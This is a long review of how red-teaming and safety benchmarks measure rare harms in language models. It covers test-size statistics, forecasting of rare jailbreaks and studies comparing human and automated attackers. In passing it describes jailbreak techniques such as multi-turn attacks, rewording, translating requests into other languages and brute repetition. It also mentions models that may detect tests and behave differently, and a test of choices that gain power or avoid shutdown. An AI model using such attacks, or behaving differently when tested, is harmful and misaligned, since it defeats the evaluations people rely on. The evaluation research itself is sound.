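The top of the fraction, raised to the power n, is the chance that the riskier model would pass a test of n prompts, and the bottom, raised to the same power, is the chance that the safer one would. If Λ is 1, both were equally likely to pass and the test provides no evidence about which one was tested. The closer Λ is to 0, the more strongly a pass favours the safer possibility. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is the riskier one by Λ gives the updated odds.

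With 520 prompts, a p of one in 1,000 and an r of 0.5, Λ is 0.77. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities were equally likely would lower the probability of the riskier one only from 50% to about 44% after a test with no failures. If the two possible harm rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.07, and the same person would go from 50% to about 7%.

Before running a test, the developer can decide how strong the evidence must be. Let τ be the largest value of Λ that the developer will accept, so that a τ of 0.1 means a clean result has to cut the odds by a factor of ten. Solving for n gives, approximately:

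n ≥ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

With p = 0.01, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the developer needs 2.3/0.005, or about 460 prompts (exactly 458), so AdvBench is large enough. If the harm is ten times rarer, the developer needs 4,602 prompts, and if it is a hundred times rarer, 46,049.

Kaur sets τ at 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one, and O is the odds, before the test, that the model is dangerous. A regulator who thinks a wrongful release is 100 times worse than a wrongful delay, and starts from even odds, needs a τ of 0.01. With that τ, the test needs 915 prompts for a harm rate of one in 100, and 92,097 for a rate of one in 10,000.

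The result is encouraging for common harms. For a harm rate of 1%, a developer needs only 138 prompts to halve the odds of the riskier possibility and 299 to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. Seven of the eight test suites Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts. She points out that a developer could use AdvBench to claim that the odds had shifted tenfold towards the safer possibility, a stronger claim than any she finds in current system cards (the documents in which developers report their tests at release). However, the "safer" model in this comparison still fails once in 200 requests. Many people would want a much lower rate of insults or bad medical advice before millions of people used the product.

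For rare harms there is a point at which the developer can't afford enough prompts. If N is the largest number of independent prompts that the developer can run, the lowest harm rate for which a clean result can meet the standard is:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

With N at 100,000, r at 0.5 and τ at 0.5, p_min is about one in 72,000. If the harm is rarer than this, even a perfect score on 100,000 prompts won't halve the odds that the model is the riskier one. Reducing those odds tenfold raises p_min to about one in 22,000. Kaur concludes that for categories of harm below the limit, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is one of these categories, because nobody has reliable figures for how often models give it.

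She also calculates when one failure is more informative than none. If a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, finding no failures in 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. When the higher rate is below about one in 750, one failure is instead stronger evidence of danger than a test with no failures is of safety.

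Kaur's paper is a preprint, and she says its mathematics is elementary and goes back to a 1983 medical article. The formulas are sound, but most of the harm rates she puts into them are assumptions, since developers have published few real ones. Harm rates also depend on the judge. A stricter judge counts more outputs as harmful, which alone could lift a category above the limit.

### What counts as one trial

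In much red-teaming, a skilled tester tries something, studies the refusal and changes her approach, rather than working through a fixed list of prompts. If she sends 100 messages this way without success, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, so n in the formulas above is 1 rather than 100. Each message depends on the ones before it, and if the tester's basic idea is wrong, they will probably all fail. For a second trial, someone else has to start from the beginning without seeing the first tester's work.

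One trial of this kind can still be worth a great deal. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against a dangerous model and q₀ the probability that it appears to succeed against an acceptable one, perhaps because the testers count an alarming but useless answer as a success. After n separate campaigns that find nothing, the likelihood ratio is:

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

Kaur illustrates the formula with hypothetical percentages. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign gives a Λ of 0.11. A developer would need roughly 4,400 benchmark prompts to get as much evidence about a harm rate of one in 1,000. But if q₁ stays at 90% and q₀ is 85%, five failed campaigns together provide slightly less evidence than that one. If q₀ is also 90%, they provide none, because the testers are just as likely to fail against a dangerous model as against a safe one. An attack success rate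 alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a failed attack proves.

To learn q₁, testers have to run the same campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur calls this a positive control. If a team can't find the ability in a model that has it, not finding it in a new model is very weak evidence that the ability is absent. She says AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

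A few control runs wouldn't settle the matter either. If testers succeed in five campaigns out of five, their true success rate could still be as low as 55%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. With a q₁ of 55% and a q₀ of 10%, one failed campaign only halves the odds, instead of cutting them by a factor of nine. Expert campaigns are expensive, so few teams are likely to run enough of them to estimate q₁ precisely. The control will also overstate the testers' ability if the new model detects the test and behaves differently, while the reference model doesn't.

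Fixed lists of prompts have their own problem with independence. Benchmark authors often write a modest number of templates and vary the wording, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse its relatives too. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. If the 520 prompts come in families of ten and ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same ρ, they are equivalent to about 153, and the bound is close to 2%. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the earlier formulas is only a rough correction, and recommends a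 statistical model that includes the dependence directly.

Her example from a real document is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The company tested 328 prompts, four of which produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the harm rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, making 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. That number matters more for a claim about deployment, because users receive individual responses. According to the card, one of the four prompts produced a bad response about half the time, which shows that failures can be spread unevenly across prompts.

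Kaur reviewed nine reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. She found only one result reported with exact counts of both failures and trials, and no company reported how strongly its results were correlated. She calls the review preliminary, and its newest document dates from May 2025, so companies may have improved their reporting since then.

In her audit of the eight test suites, she takes up a harder question, whether each could distinguish a model with a 1% harm rate from one with a 0.5% rate. The chance of detecting the difference ranged from 15% to 59%, and she calculates that raising it to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. The audit measures only whether the suites are big enough. One suite tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions, so ranking the suites by these figures makes little sense.

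A larger suite wouldn't help if its prompts didn't represent real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real people had typed into chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Some of this gap is expected, since most people aren't trying to attack a chatbot, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of genuine attacks to use instead. But the rule of three applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Zero failures on AdvBench therefore puts no limit on the harm rate in real use, unless the developer has reason to think the failure rates in the two settings are related.

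### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to catch

Kaur's limit applies to tests that record only whether each prompt produced a failure. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, use this randomness to get more information from each prompt. They wanted to predict failures among billions of daily queries from tests with a few hundred or a few thousand queries.

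A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A hundred jailbreaks may all fail when a tester tries each once, even if one has an elicitation probability of one in a million and another has one of one in 200. Researchers have measured how the highest elicitation probability grows as they test more queries, then extended the trend to a much larger number of queries.

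The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, E, of every test query.
2. Turn each one into a score, s = −ln(−ln E), which rises as E rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries that score above s) = a × s + b.
4. For a deployment with n queries, find the score that only one query in n should exceed, s(n) = −(ln n + b) / a, and convert it back into a probability.

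The fit determines a and b. Because a is negative, the predicted score rises as n grows. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0045%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 0.09%. If the trend is a straight line, the probability should be about 0.7% for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and about 3% for the most dangerous in 100,000. A developer who had seen no elicitation probability above 0.09% would know to expect a usable jailbreak after release.

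The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and give some intuitive reasons for the choice but no proof. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and estimating how cold it is further down. The method could fail in the same way as such an estimate, which would be wrong if the lake had a deeper layer where the temperature drops abruptly, as many lakes do.

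For their main experiment, the researchers chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about biological agents. For each, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safeguards write 100,000 queries meant to make another model reveal a key fact, and they discarded any query that already contained the answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the most dangerous query would be among 10,000 to 90,000, then checked the forecasts against queries they had held back. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before their safety training.

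When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For the average to reach 1.7 when 72% of the forecasts missed by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even the bad misses were usually small in absolute terms. But the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and a forecast that is far too low is dangerous for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

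The researchers also estimated the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one answer. The calculation is the same as the one for the 520 prompts, except that every query has its own probability of failure:

1 − (1 − E₁)(1 − E₂) … (1 − Eₙ)

An attacker who sends enough jailbreak queries could have a high chance of succeeding at least once, even when no single query is likely to work.

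In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of background instructions. The aim was to find instructions that would make it choose an option that gave it more power or kept it from being shut down. The forecasts of the worst case were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the simpler method. The forecasts can also guide spending on automated red-teaming, in which a program writes the attacks. A team with a fixed budget can generate many attacks with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Choosing by the forecasts gave the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two differed by more than a factor of 100.

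Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 prompts may be too low. Jones and colleagues generated 1.9 million queries in the main experiment, and computing will probably get cheaper. But a single model wrote all the queries from the same instructions, with only the question changed, so they were far from 1.9 million independent attempts by different attackers.

The researchers also saved money by choosing something easy to measure. In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, E was the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, which they could calculate without generating any answers, though a model might give away the same information in other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated answers and searched them for a key term. In some cases, no query in the sample worked more than half the time, but the most dangerous query in the larger set did. The researchers'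 forecast correctly predicted this in 75% of those cases.

### Sampling from a less safe copy of the model

Newer methods measure elicitation probabilities directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows that a test can miss many failures if it collects only one answer per request. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five small models that anyone can download. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

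Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this less safe copy, and corrected for the alteration. Suppose the copy gives a certain harmful answer once in ten attempts and the original gives it once in 10,000. The researchers count each appearance as one-thousandth of a failure, because the original gives that answer one-thousandth as often. If it appears 50 times in 500 samples, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original's rate. Ordinary sampling would most likely have found nothing in 500 attempts. In their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy.

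*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model to produce them. For the events that were easiest to check, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The estimates could still be wrong by a factor of about 16. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers chose events whose true probability they could verify, such as certain words or word fragments appearing in the output. Judging whether an agent has done something catastrophic would be harder.

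Kaur wrote that her limit would change if somebody found a way to study rare harms without needing ten times as many trials for a harm ten times rarer. Importance sampling seems to do this, but only for the random variation in a model's answers to one fixed prompt. It doesn't tell the developer which prompts to worry about. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside tester with an ordinary account doesn't have.

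A test's result can depend heavily on how its prompts are worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. When they asked Phi-4, a Microsoft model, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. For one of the rewordings, which asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs most "potently", it was 19%. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have underestimated the risk from that rewording by a factor of about 200,000. The researchers also used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but both groups came from the same source, so the method may not work as well for prompts from elsewhere.

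Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers may adjust to a new model and that people may find new uses for it. Developers must first define the unwanted behaviour, because the method can't estimate an elicitation probability for a failure that nobody has described. They can use it to forecast how often a model will explain how to make a particular poison, but not to discover a kind of harm they hadn't listed.

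*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to get more realistic queries. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for types of misbehaviour that nobody had listed beforehand, which also partly addresses the need to define failure in advance. After release, the developer repeats the measurements on real traffic to check its predictions. The simulation covers only one reply at a time, though the researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated longer exchanges. It also may not reproduce the tools the model was using.

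Replaying conversations from an old model can't show how people will use abilities that model lacked. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation becomes less able to measure events when they are rare enough. If a developer replayed 100,000 independent conversations and found no example of some behaviour, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate at about three in 100,000, or 30 per million.

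## Experiments comparing human, automated and human–LLM red-teaming

The prompts for a safety test can come from people, from a program, or from people working with a large language model (human–LLM red-teaming). Researchers have run experiments on all three since 2022. Programs have become very good at reaching the goals they are given, but it is much less clear that they help a developer decide which goals to set.

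### Two founding studies from 2022

Before 2022, developers who wanted to know whether a chatbot would say something offensive usually paid people to write test questions. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, gave the job to a language model instead. Most of them worked at DeepMind, an AI company, and their target was a chatbot built on the company's Gopher model, which has 280 billion parameters. Their method was a loop with three steps:

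1. A language model writes test questions.
2. The chatbot answers them.
3. A classifier reads each exchange and flags the offensive answers.

Gopher also generated the questions. At first the researchers gave it only the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. They collected 500,000 usable questions this way, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

The researchers then used these failures to generate harder questions. In the most aggressive version, they trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. The share of questions that drew an offensive reply rose more than tenfold, to over 40%. But most of the questions were now versions of a single successful one, which asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, and 78% contained the word "invisible".

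The researchers compared their models' questions with 2,598 that paid workers had written for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, the older collection of attempts to provoke chatbots. A question-writing model with gentler training matched the workers in the variety of its questions and in how often they drew an offensive reply. But about 36% of the workers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the untrained model's and at most 19% of the trained models'. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and programs find different failures, and presented their method as a complement to manual testing.

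The weak point of the loop is the classifier. The researchers trained it on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, so it was likely to miss kinds of offensive reply that the dataset lacked, however many questions the model wrote. They also found other harms, such as replies in which the chatbot gave out real people's phone numbers as its own, but they had to think of each kind of harm before they could search for it.

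A few months later, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, described a much larger effort by people. Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly through an online marketplace for small jobs, and collected 38,961 attacks. Each attack went like this:

1. The worker picks a topic and writes a short description of the plan.
2. The worker talks to an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns, without knowing which model is behind it.
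3. At every turn the assistant offers two replies, and the worker picks the more harmful one.
4. At the end the worker rates the attack's success from 0 to 4.

The researchers also used the choices from the third step to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is, and used its scores to build safer assistants. They compared four types of assistant, each in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The first was a plain language model. The second was given examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The third generated 16 replies at a time and kept those that the preference model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to produce replies that the preference model scored highly.

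The preference model's scores showed the RLHF assistants getting harder to attack as they got larger, and showed no trend for the other types. The RLHF result is weaker evidence because the researchers had trained those assistants to do well on the same scores. The workers' own ratings of how well their attacks succeeded showed no clear trend with size. The assistants that chose among 16 replies were the hardest to attack overall, though often only because they were evasive.

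People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 transcripts on the scale the workers had used. Agreement among the workers and reviewers was 0.32 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose only to 0.55 when the researchers left out the workers' ratings and reduced the scale to yes or no. An attack success rate based on such judgements is unreliable even before it is compared with another rate.

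The workers chose their own goals, with only a short list of example topics as a guide. About 50 of the 324 workers produced 80% of the attacks. Some, who were paid by the task, filled in the same template repeatedly, much as Gopher's questions had kept returning to invisibility. Ganguli and colleagues, who called the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded", observed no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python programs. When Anthropic's own staff tested the models informally, they found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the workers' data.

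### Dividing the work between people and a model

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduces AdaTest, a tool in which a language model writes tests and people pick out the good ones. The work is divided this way because a language model can quickly write hundreds of tests, many of which make no sense, while people are slow to write tests but quick to judge them.

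Suppose a tester wants to check a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The tester starts with a few neutral statements about identity that the classifier labels correctly. GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 similar statements, and the tool runs them through the classifier and lists the most likely failures first. The tester keeps the valid tests and sorts them into subtopics, and GPT-3 uses them as examples for its next batch. One round of this was enough to show that a commercial Microsoft classifier labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative.

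Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with a background in machine learning to find as many failures as they could in eight minutes, sometimes with AdaTest and sometimes with CheckList, an earlier tool for which testers write their own tests and templates. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Someone did worse with it only once, by a single test. Much of the gain seems to have come from small variations that few people would bother to write. For instance, the classifier got "I really liked this place" right but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral.

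Another 24 people, with no technical background, looked for harmless political statements that a content-moderation model would wrongly label as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a tool that only showed them the model's output as they typed. This figure is less reliable than the one for experts because everyone used the simpler tool first, for five minutes, and then AdaTest, for ten. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice.

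Half of these 24 people were progressives and half were conservatives, and each wrote statements for both sides. Independent raters accepted tests about twice as often when people wrote them from their own political perspective. GPT-3 could generate variations, but the quality of the tests still depended on whether the person knew how people on that side talk.

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, thought that AdaTest relied too much on the model, because testers could accept or reject its suggestions but had no direct way to ask for something else. Their successor tool, AdaTest++, takes requests in plain English, such as one for sarcastic film reviews, and lets testers mark an answer "not sure" as well as "pass" or "fail".

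AdaTest++ lets the tester propose a hypothesis and judge the results while the language model writes the test sentences. One expert who tried an early version noticed that the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would mislabel any sentence that begins with good news and ends with bad. In AdaTest++, a tester can check a guess like this by asking the language model for twenty such sentences and running them through the classifier.

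Six employees of a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each to test either a sentiment classifier or a question-answering bot. They found an average of 0.83 failures per minute. Earlier studies had reported 0.2 to 0.5 with CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with the original AdaTest, but their participants had simpler tasks. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the extra control AdaTest++ gives users helped them find failures faster.

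The language model generated 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the bot. The six participants supplied most of the ideas about where to look, at least at first. Of the 27 topics they created themselves, only two overlapped. One participant tested the bot's arithmetic because a child's maths textbook was lying nearby. A seventh participant would probably have added several more topics.

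None of these tests required much expertise to judge. For example, anyone can see that "I am a racial minority" isn't a negative statement. The fivefold and tenfold gains may be much smaller when only a chemist or virologist can judge the answers, because the experts would still need just as long to judge each one.

### Direct comparisons from 2024 to 2026

By 2024 several research groups had built defences that blocked nearly all of the automated attacks in common use. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested four such defences against experienced human red-teamers. They gave both the red-teamers and the automated attacks a fixed set of goals, 240 harmful requests from HarmBench.

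A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to get the model to fulfil each request. If the result was only partly successful, a second person started again from scratch, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected the result. A language model made the final check. The researchers compared the human red-teamers with six automated attacks, and counted a request as an automated success if any of the six worked.

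On three of the defences, the people's success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the combined programs. On the fourth, Cygnet, the people succeeded with 70.4% of the requests. Cygnet's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, but Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because the set-ups differed. A defence called RR had looked weaker than Cygnet against automated attacks, but the people found it harder to break. A developer who relied on the automated results to choose between the two would have picked the one more vulnerable to human attackers.

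The human red-teamers had the advantage of being able to hold a conversation with the model, while each automated attack had to work in a single message. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks of HarmBench requests took more than one turn. The researchers knew of an automated multi-turn attack, but its code wasn't available when they ran the study. They suggest limiting people to one turn in a future experiment, which would help separate the effect of human skill from the effect of conversation.

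Li and colleagues also tested a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. After 240 hours of work, the human red-teamers had recovered more of that knowledge than all six automated attacks combined, by 25.6 points. They still did worse than on HarmBench, and Li and colleagues suspect this was because none of them had technical experience in biosecurity.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, reached the opposite conclusion. They work for Dreadnode, a company that makes AI red-teaming tools and runs Crucible, a website where anyone can attack language models that guard a secret or follow some other rule. Dreadnode set the goals, and the site automatically checked whether each attack succeeded. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. Users who automated at least part of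 their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who did everything by hand.

The users chose their own methods, so this was not a controlled experiment. Only about 5% of the attacks on a challenge involved any automation, and people who can script an attack may well be better attackers in other ways. The method of sorting the users further weakened the comparison. As a starting point, Mulla and colleagues labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who typed five messages and lost interest would count as a failure of manual red-teaming.

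The number of attempts also matters. Across the site, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt independently had that chance, 20 attempts would solve a challenge 33% of the time and 200 attempts would solve it 98% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and some challenges were far harder than others, but a program that tries ten times as often has a large advantage even if its individual attempts are no better. Criminals can write scripts as well, so developers still have to worry about attacks that succeed by persistence.

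Users who mixed manual and automated sessions on the same challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation. This is weak evidence against human–LLM red-teaming, because many people may have turned to a script only after getting stuck by hand, which would leave the mixed group with the harder cases. On some challenges that called for a creative idea, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who automated. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out.

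A year later Dreadnode had automated much of that work as well. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an AI agent that runs a whole red-teaming exercise after a person tells it in ordinary language what to test. The agent selects attacks from more than 45 methods, runs them, scores the answers and writes the report. Their case study, published in May 2026, tested Llama Scout, a mid-sized model that Meta had released the year before. The 68 goals came from Dreadnode's own datasets of harmful content and bias. The agent carried out 674 attacks in about three hours without anyone writing code, and the paper reports a success rate of 85%.

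The paper's breakdown doesn't support an 85% success rate, at least in the ordinary sense of success. It lists 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so Llama Scout gave at least some of the forbidden help in 62.5% of the attacks. The 85% comes from 573 "findings". Only 421 attacks got anything out of the model, so at least 152 of those findings must be refusals, and 152 is also the number of findings that the agent rated low in severity. The paper gives success rates of 100%, 100% and 96% for the three attack methods. These can't average to 85%, so they must measure something else, perhaps the share of goals that at least one attack reached.

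One model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can give exaggerated verdicts, and their system lets a person correct them. They also say they haven't compared the agent's choices with human experts', so their claim to have cut the work from weeks to hours rests on their experience rather than on a measurement. Llama Scout was also not a difficult target, since by the paper's count 80% of attacks worked without disguising the request.

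Even so, 401 jailbreaks in an afternoon would be very useful to a developer if most of them are real, and some of the examples are serious. The study also suggests that the human advantage found in 2024 may be out of date. The programs tested then were limited to one message, but Dreadnode's agent can attack over a whole conversation, and the method it used to do this was among its most successful.

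### When success rates can be compared

The dispute over Dreadnode's 85% illustrates a wider problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that are barely comparable. They say a comparison makes sense only if the two rates estimate the same kind of quantity and the tests measure it accurately. Similarly, if more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better.

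One of their examples is a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The researchers collected 392 answers to each request for the new method and kept the one that looked most harmful, but collected only one answer per request for the old method. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be.

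Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft tested a small version of Llama 2, an older Meta model, without any jailbreak method. They sent it 160 supposedly harmful requests and collected 50 answers to each, with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88%, also with about 50 tries per request. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of these methods seems to have come from repetition.

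The judge can also create a difference where none exists. Let α be the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F the share of failed attacks that it mistakes for successes. The rate that researchers can expect to measure is:

measured rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

Two models can be equally safe and still get different measured rates, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose α is 50% for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. If T is 0.9 and F is 0.3 for the first model, its measured rate will be 60%. If T is 0.76 and F is 0.16 for the second, its rate will be 46%, and a reader would wrongly conclude from the 14-point gap that it was safer. T and F can differ between models when, for example, one model refuses in an unusual way that the judge misclassifies.

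Some of the requests in these tests were harmless, and developers learn nothing about safety from attacks that succeed on harmless requests. The 160 requests were supposed to break the usage policies of the big AI companies, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly acceptable.

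Human and automated red-teaming are also hard to compare because there is no natural unit of effort. Li and colleagues compared up to three people, with half an hour each, against six programs with their standard settings. The gap might have been very different if they had given the people five minutes or let the programs run for a week. The fairest approach would probably be to give both sides the same budget in money and report how many distinct failures each found.

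Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that only aims to show that a failure exists from their criticism, since one working jailbreak is enough to show that. Most developers who use red-teaming to find things to fix can therefore ignore the problem. It matters for claims that one model is safer than another, or that automated red-teaming now works better than human red-teaming.

### Whether automation solves the problem of coverage

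If the goals are poorly chosen, a program that beats people at reaching them could still miss most of what goes wrong after release. The table shows who chose the goals in each experiment.

| Experiment | Who chose the goals | Who or what attacked | Who or what judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | The researchers chose the type of harm | A language model | A classifier |
| Ganguli and colleagues | The crowdworkers | The crowdworkers | The crowdworkers, a preference model and, for a sample, reviewers |
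| Ribeiro and Lundberg | The researchers set topics and users added subtopics | A language model guided by users | The users |
| Rastogi and colleagues | The researchers set the task and users chose most topics for the bot | Users and a language model | The users |
| Li and colleagues | The creators of HarmBench | Professional red-teamers, and six programs | Reviewers and a language model |
| Mulla and colleagues | Dreadnode | Users of the site, by hand or with scripts | An automatic check |
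| Dheekonda and colleagues | Dreadnode | An AI agent | The language model that wrote the attacks |

In all of these experiments, people decided what kinds of harm to look for. Independent researcher Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, thinks this is why automation's wins mean less than they seem to. A program can search a benchmark's fixed list of harms faster and more cheaply than people can, but it can't detect harms missing from the list. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a list was written for and the people who end up using the system.

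The argument is that the list of harms reflects whoever wrote it, at present mostly English speakers who have American or British law in mind. A test built from the list will rarely turn up a harm that isn't on it. Searching the list more thoroughly doesn't help, because spotting a missing entry usually takes someone who knows the place where that harm occurs.

Gaikwad supports this with cases from other fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. When Ross Anderson studied cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that thieves had exploited badly built systems and careless bank procedures, and had almost never broken the mathematics. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as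 often in Black patients as in white ones. The original tests were sound within their scope, but more of the same tests would not have revealed the problem.

Gaikwad tested whether something similar happens with AI by giving a small Llama model 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) in the other languages. Gaikwad had to leave out another 25 requests, which were for copyrighted text. The model would recite song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent Yoruba, so its failure to produce Yoruba lyrics wasn't evidence about its safeguards.

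The result is only suggestive. By the rule of three, zero failures on 75 English requests is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4%. The 375 attempts were the same 75 requests five times over, so they provide less evidence than 375 different requests would. A small language model judged the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the ones in Yoruba. Gaikwad acknowledges most of these limits and calls the experiment an existence proof.

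The experiment also counts slightly against the third step of the argument. The harms were all on HarmBench's list already, and a program found the failures in about two hours on an ordinary computer, though a person had to supply the idea of trying other languages. Gaikwad cites an automated method that did something similar on a larger scale, with up to 195% more failures reported in long non-English conversations than in single English messages, but this comparison varies both language and conversation length. So the evidence better fits a division of labour, in which people widen the search and programs carry it out, than the view that automation can't help with coverage.

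Gaikwad may also overstate how well automation does within the list. Gaikwad says that automated attackers outperform humans on HarmBench, but professional red-teamers easily outperformed automated attackers there in 2024. Newer programs might well reverse that result.

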